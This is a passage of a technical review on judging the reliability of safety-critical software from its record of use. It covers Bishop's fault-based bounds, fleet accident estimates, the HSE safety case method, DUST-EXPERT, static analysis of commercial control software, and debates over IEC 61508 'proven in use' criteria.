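Bishop tested the method on two programs with known faults. One, with 12 faults, calculates the power of a nuclear reactor and decides whether to shut it down. The scale factor was 346 when he switched from inputs clustered around central values to inputs clustered at the extremes, but only 1.2 when he switched to the extremes from evenly spread inputs. The other program, with 28 faults, processes descriptions of antennas for the European Space Agency. Its scale factor was 1.1 for a switch in one direction and 3.8 in the other. Bishop measured how often each fault caused a failure under each profile and calculated the expected failure rate before and after a switch. The rate stayed below the rescaled bound in every case he plotted. He knew N for both programs, so these experiments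 support the rescaling but not the estimation of N.

For the industrial control logic, Bishop calculated an average scale factor of 1,893 for a switch from uniformly random inputs to inputs chosen to exercise the outputs. The actual failure probability rose by about three orders of magnitude and would have exceeded a bound based on that factor. It stayed below a bound based on a factor of 3,775, which assumes that the faults are in the worst-affected parts of the logic. An assessor who uses the average factor assumes that the faults are not concentrated in those parts.

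The buyer of a black box can't use this method alone, because it requires a count of how often each block runs at both sites, but a supplier with the source code could collect the counts. Arguments that the program probably has no fault are less affected by a change of profile. The 74% chance that the control logic was free of faults applies under any profile, provided that the estimate of N included faults that only the new profile would trigger.

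### Targets that testing cannot reach

In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety regulator recommended against setting extreme reliability targets for software. It said that safety cases should require no more than the "quite modest" reliability that can be demonstrated. Realistic testing can usually demonstrate failure rates only down to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per hour, far above civil aviation's target of 10⁻⁹.

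In 2013, Bishop proposed to close the gap by counting accidents over the lifetime of a fleet. Let p_acc be the chance that a failure causes an accident and p_fix the chance that it leads to a successful fix, so that d, the number of failures per fault, is 1/p_fix. The expected number of accidents is then at most

N × p_acc/p_fix

For his hypothetical aircraft system, N is 1, p_acc is 0.001 and p_fix is 0.1, which gives 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. The formula doesn't include the software's failure rate, and it doesn't need the fleet size as long as the airlines ground the fleet after each failure. If each fix takes three months and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime, the figure rises to 0.021. The formula also covers specification mistakes if N includes them, but it assumes that fixes never introduce new faults.

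To compare this with the target, Bishop divided by the fleet's total operating hours, but his paper gets that total wrong. He assumed sales of 10 units a month for five years, with each unit in use 60% of the time. His own equation gives 10 × 0.6 × 60²/2 = 10,800 months of operation, or about 7.9 million hours, but the paper gives 16 million. Correcting the total doubles his accident rates, so with three-month fixes the rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour instead of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Bishop wrote that fixing faults faster, for example within one month, could bring the rate below 10⁻⁹, but with the corrected hours it is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ even if the fleet is grounded after every failure. With grounding, the fleet would meet the target about eight months after the five-year period, once it had passed 10 million hours.

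The average also doesn't show that the risk is highest at first, when the accident rate could be as high as 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Bishop conceded that early users could face a greater risk, and that regulators do not accept this type of argument. He thought the argument might work better to support a claim that the critical code has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be a 98% chance that the software never caused an accident.

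Operators can limit the risk to early users by keeping the fleet small until it has a record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how fast it can then grow, using autonomous vehicles as their example. Using Strigini and Povyakalo's 2013 method, they turn a prior probability of no fault and a period without mishaps into a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that has, say, a 95% chance of being free of mishaps too. The horizon is a multiple of the operation so far:

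| Prior probability of no fault | Horizon for 95% confidence, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 10 |

With a prior probability of 0.92 that there is no fault, a fleet of fixed size that has run for two months without a mishap can run for another ten. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If new vehicles arrive at a constant rate, a horizon of k times the past operating time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the past calendar time, so a multiple of five becomes 1.45. After five years, the horizon is another 7.2 years, or 5.8 if production doubles at that point. Whatever the fleet's size or operating time, the initial chance that it will ever have a mishap is at most 8%, the chance that there is a fault.

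The answer therefore still depends heavily on a belief about N. Bishop and colleagues thought that a high prior could be plausible for a vehicle with a narrow task and a simple safety monitor, such as a truck in a mine, but not for a self-driving car sold to the public. For such cars they offered only an approximation for early trials. If a developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap, one month with one test car justifies three more vehicle-months. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month.

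The argument no longer holds after a single mishap, and a software update weakens it unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe. Bishop and colleagues also considered whether the 2013 limit on lifetime accidents could be used instead once mishaps begin. They warned that it might not work for machine learning, because attempts to remove a fault may just make the failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

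## How did the HSE reports and later work turn usage evidence into a safety case?

A bound on the failure rate does not cover what happens after a failure. A controller that fails once in 27 years may be safe enough for a plant with a relief valve but far too dangerous for one without. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome therefore treated the record of use in their work for HSE as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

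Of Adelard's two reports, CRR 337/2001 surveys the available evidence, and CRR 336/2001 sets out how to build a safety case from it.

### Building the case in stages

Bishop and colleagues recommended the same five stages for any system, with or without SOUP:

- the preliminary stage sets the safety requirements, whatever technology the system will use;
- the architectural stage chooses the hardware and software, and decides what evidence each part will need;
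- the implementation stage collects the tests and analyses, and checks that they gave the expected results;
- the installation stage sets up operating procedures, including ways to report faults and work around them, since the buyer often can't fix SOUP directly;
- the operational stage checks whether the system is safe in practice, and updates the case after every change.

SOUP affects the architectural stage most. For each possible design, the engineers work out how each component could fail dangerously. The controller in the chemical plant, for example, could miss a rise in pressure and let the reactor keep running. The engineers can then limit the effects of the failure or produce evidence that it is too improbable to need a defence.

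Engineers can limit the effects in several ways. Partitioning isolates the SOUP from the rest of the system. A "wrapper" is a layer of software that blocks features the system doesn't need and can check whether the results are credible. Engineers can also use two different products for the same task, add a watchdog that detects when the software has locked up, or install a safeguard outside the computer, such as the relief valve.

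An "evidence profile" for each component summarises the available tests, analyses, field experience and third-party certificates. It can also record the program's size, its hours of use and how stable it has been. With the 1996 bound, those figures allow a rough estimate of the failure rate.

A defence can be worth as much as a great deal of extra use. The bound for the controller was about 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Suppose that the relief valve copes with nine in ten of the dangerous failures. The rate of failures that nothing catches is then at most 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which moves from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range. To get the same improvement from the bound alone, the supplier would need ten times as many hours of use. (This example does not come from the HSE reports.)

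Tests and field experience are "black-box" evidence, because an engineer can collect them without seeing inside the component. Analysis of the code or the development process is "white-box" evidence. CRR 336 gives criteria for deciding when black-box evidence is enough. In general, evidence has to be more rigorous at higher SILs, where source code analysis may be essential. A buyer who can't obtain the code may then have to choose another product or avoid SOUP altogether.

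Under the method, organisations should also keep monitoring SOUP after they install it. They should standardise on a few products, obtain the suppliers' fault histories and share reports of problems between sites. They should try new versions in less critical systems first, so that each version has some hours of use before it goes into a more critical one. Those hours also strengthen the evidence profile for the next safety case.

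### DUST-EXPERT

Bishop and colleagues illustrated the method with DUST-EXPERT, Adelard's advisory program on explosive dusts. To set the program's safety target, Clement, Cottam and colleagues, in *The Development of a Commercial "Shrink-Wrapped Application" to Safety Integrity Level 2*, assumed that failures of explosion vents would kill one worker in 100,000 each year, which put the vents at SIL 1. They put the program at SIL 2 because its advice could contribute to such a failure. Within SIL 2, they aimed for the strict end, about one wrong answer in a thousand.

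Adelard wrote the application, but it depended on several commercial products. The safety case listed what could go wrong with each product and what else would catch the failure:

| Product | Use | Dangerous failure | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows | Runs the program | Display or file access fails | The user sees a crash or freeze |
| LPA Prolog | Runs the calculation rules | Faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
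| Microsoft Visual C++ | Builds the user interface | Faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests, statistical tests |
| IFAD toolbox | Predicts the correct answers for tests | Wrong prediction | The program is unlikely to make a matching mistake |
| Microsoft Visual Test | Automates tests | Misses a failure | Manual tests, tests by HSE |

The main evidence for these products was their large user base and their suppliers' track records. The safety case used field data only to support the correctness of the run-time system, and it had none for its claims about accuracy, security or ease of use. Visual C++ had many users, but none of them had compiled DUST-EXPERT, and a compiler fault may affect only certain programs.

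The statistical tests addressed this problem by running the program and the SOUP together. Clement and colleagues generated 3,800 random test cases, weighted towards the calculations people use most, and compared the answers with those of a formal model of the program. All 3,800 agreed. By the 3/T rule, this gives 95% confidence that the program gives no more than about one wrong answer in 1,270 consultations. The result applies only to the version of Windows they tested, so moving to a new version means rerunning at least all the test cases.

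The team ran the model on a different processor and operating system, so that a fault in either would be unlikely to affect both sets of answers. But they had derived part of the application from the model, so a mistake in the model could appear in both. This happened in a small way when two calculations unexpectedly gave negative answers, which the model had also predicted. The cause was a poor choice of constraints on the calculation methods, which a comparison with the model could not reveal.

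Adelard also compared the database of dust properties with the source book and found about 70 errors in roughly 17,600 values, even though HSE had checked the database before Adelard received it. At the end of testing, the program had 31 known faults. Only one, which let users bypass the password on parts of the database, was even remotely related to safety.

DUST-EXPERT was easier to justify than the industrial controller would be, because Adelard had its own source code and specification, and its tests could cover the whole program. A buyer of the controller might have neither the source code nor a precise specification.

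### Looking inside a product with ten years of use

Adelard and City took on a harder case soon afterwards. A client wanted to use a commercial control system in a new safety application. The system had been in use for more than ten years, and its software had over 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 lines of assembler. This time the analysts had the source code.

In *Software Criticality Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2002) first ranked the parts of the software by their importance to safety. They used both the design documents and the code, and found that a ranking based on the documents alone would have been misleading. This is a problem for anyone who can get the documents from a supplier but not the code.

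The ranking also assumed that the less critical parts could not interfere with the critical ones. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003), in *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, checked this by static analysis, which examines code without running it. They looked for mistakes that are wrong whatever the program is supposed to do, such as writing to another part's memory. They expected years of use to have revealed most of the large and obvious faults, but some of the mistakes they were looking for cause failures so rarely that they can survive many thousands of hours of operation.

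For every thousand lines of code, their tools produced about 100 warnings. The analysts inspected these and passed about ten on to the client's experts, who accepted one as a real finding. The work took about three person-days per thousand lines, a total of roughly 300 person-days. The next table compares the findings with those from the product's field history and from other work, such as stress tests. The figures are percentages of all findings.

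| Source | Major or critical safety faults | Minor safety faults | Violations of good practice | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field experience | 14.9 | 11.2 | 0 | 26.1 |
| Static analysis | 0 | 9.5 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| Other analysis and tests | 2.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 18.3 |

Field experience revealed 86% of the known major faults, which is a good reason to take usage seriously. Most faults from the field involved timing, communication protocols or mismatches between hardware and software, and static analysis of the code's structure would have detected only a few of them. But the product had been on sale for a decade, and the other analysis and tests still found the remaining 14%. Static analysis came last, after the supplier had corrected the faults from the field, so the table doesn't show what it would have found in the original code.

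Bishop and colleagues also applied the 1996 bound. They took 3 million hours of use and about 90 safety-related faults, and assumed that the supplier had fixed each one after a single failure:

MTTF ≥ (2.718 × 3,000,000)/90 ≈ 91,000 hours

They rounded this to 100,000 hours, the MTTF the client needed for the system to run for 100 hours during a shutdown with at most a one in a thousand chance of failure. The unrounded figure gives a chance of 1.1 in a thousand, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind. The assumption about fixes matters much more. If the supplier needed ten failures to fix each fault, the bound would be only 9,100 hours and the chance of failure about 1%.

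They didn't explain the figure of 90, but it is close to the total number of safety-related findings, which was about 80, judging by their percentages. If it came from there, it allows for few undiscovered faults. They also warned that major upgrades could make the result worse, and the code contained recently changed modules with little or no history. They therefore checked the field data separately to show that every module in the new application was stable and had run for long enough without changes. They concluded that the two analyses together gave "some confidence" that the most critical functions would meet the target.

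### Smart sensors for nuclear plants

The nuclear industry then faced the same problem in much smaller devices called smart sensors, which are measuring instruments with a microprocessor inside. According to Adelard, manufacturers had stopped making many of the analogue versions by 2005, so plants had little choice but to use smart ones. The manufacturers sold these as black boxes. A study for the British nuclear industry that year tried out the criticality and static analyses on smart sensors and looked at how to get the necessary information from manufacturers.

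A sensor's job is simple enough that analysis can sometimes provide a guarantee that a record of use cannot. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) analysed the code of one sensor to show that its output never goes down when its input goes up. If the output is correct at 100 and 101 degrees, then at any temperature in between it must lie between those two values. A limited set of tests can therefore guarantee a maximum error over the sensor's whole range, however often each temperature occurs in use.

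Adelard's later work depends on how far the manufacturer will cooperate. Emphasis is a detailed assessment for manufacturers that cooperate. In 2019, Emerson described the assessment of two of its Rosemount transmitters, one for pressure (SIL 3) and one for temperature (SIL 2). For each, Emerson answered more than 300 questions and supplied over 150 documents about design and procedures. Emerson and Adelard wrote that this went deeper than other certification audits, but both had an interest in saying so.

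Many manufacturers are less forthcoming. Energiforsk's *Software certification in nuclear I&C components* (2022) points out that they regard their software as valuable intellectual property and may gain little by sharing information about it. Cogs, which Adelard developed for the British nuclear industry, is meant for products from such manufacturers. It starts with a fixed set of claims about the component's behaviour, such as its function, performance and reliability, and accepts different kinds of evidence for each. A 2019 version for programmable controllers uses information that the supplier is likely to have made public. An engineer with only sales figures and a fault list could at least start with that version, although it doesn't make the fault list more complete.

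### What became of the reports

The guidance that HSE proposed in 2001 does not seem to have appeared, and Adelard's website still describes it as a proposal. The National Archives now hosts the reports, along with all other HSE research reports more than six years old.

Adelard's own work for the nuclear industry is the clearest sign of influence. The 2002 criticality analysis cites CRR 336, and the smart sensor study reused its methods. Sofia Guerra of Adelard, who worked on both code analyses, later helped write International Atomic Energy Agency guidance on justifying commercial devices in nuclear plants. Outside Adelard, Ladkin and Littlewood listed the worst-case bound in 2015 among the limited work on predicting reliability from a record of use, but Littlewood was Bishop and Bloomfield's colleague at City, so this isn't very independent evidence either.

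British regulators have reached similar conclusions about evidence, though little suggests that they took them from the HSE reports. In 2022, a consortium called ATLAS reviewed 52 documents on software reliability for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately, and that engineers might need to combine two or more. All the nuclear companies it consulted wanted more guidance, and HSE had proposed to provide guidance two decades earlier.

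### Ladkin's criticism of the standard

IEC 61508 has kept its own test for past use, which some of the people who maintain the standard thought was too easy to pass. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to the system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) reported that the German national committee considered the criteria in the 2010 edition inappropriate. That edition requires "sufficiently similar" use, and in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, Ladkin (2013) used a hypothetical temperature sensor to show how this could go wrong.

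The sensor's software has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier then has to replace some of the chips around it, and shows convincingly that the new ones carry out every instruction as the old ones did. In earlier plants, the temperature was normally about 100°C. When it occasionally rose to 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which also restarted the software. The new plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day. This is within the sensor's specification, so an assessor accepts the use as sufficiently similar.

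But the new chips report errors more often in these conditions, sometimes four at once. The third time this happens without a restart, the error log overflows and the software stops. The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows one such failure in more than ten years.

Half a million hours was nominally enough for SIL 1, even with 99% confidence. (Ladkin wrote 95%, but the figure he used gives 99%.) More hours of the earlier kind of use would not have helped. Another, less obvious weakness of the record was that the part of the software that failed was the part that recorded failures.

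Ladkin and Littlewood described a real case in which it would have been hard even to define similar use. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors jammed the signals anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly. Nobody comparing the old and new sites would have thought to include satellite reception.

In Ladkin's story, the repaired sensor then runs for another half a million hours without failure in the right conditions. A customer now wants it for SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours, so the careful supplier has to ask for two or three more years. A competitor with poorer records sells its own sensor for SIL 2 at once, because it followed the development methods that IEC 61508 recommends. The assessor is right to accept this under the standard. Tightening the test for past use without changing the other routes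 could therefore push customers towards products with less evidence.

Ricque (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, also objected on practical grounds that stricter conditions would make the route useless for end users and programmable controllers, and perhaps leave it only for very small pieces of firmware. They would also conflict with IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, unless it changed. He was probably right about controllers, which raise the same difficulty as operating systems. But an engineer who can't meet the conditions can still use the usage record as part of a wider case, as Bishop and colleagues did with the commercial control system.

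In a 2017 paper, Bishop and Povyakalo partly relaxed the demand for identical use by calculating what confidence an engineer can claim when the tests and the actual use have different profiles. This helps an engineer who knows something about the difference, but it would not have helped Ladkin's supplier, who didn't know that the difference mattered.

In the same discussion, Martyn Thomas (2013) proposed that an assessor review the safety case after any failure or change. If the case no longer held, the owner would have to show by other means that the system was safe, or take it out of service. The owner would therefore bear the risk of a mistaken claim. The proposal resembles the operational stage of the HSE method.

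The German committee finished a three-page rewrite on 4 July 2013. In the message that Loebl answered, Ladkin said that it set out the conditions under which past failures can predict future ones. He hoped that the IEC would publish it as a technical specification and perhaps include it in the next edition, then planned for 2016. The IEC published a ten-page specification, limited to SIL 2, in July 2016. According to the British version, BSI's *PD IEC/TS 61508-3-1* (2016), engineers often reuse software in an application that "might be slightly different" from the original one. Ladkin's supplier was also in this situation.

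The next edition has taken much longer. National committees did not vote on a draft of the software part until the spring of 2025. The draft (IEC, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on confidence in offline tools, which include compilers and test tools like those used for DUST-EXPERT. One clause covers the confidence an engineer can draw from a tool's history of use.
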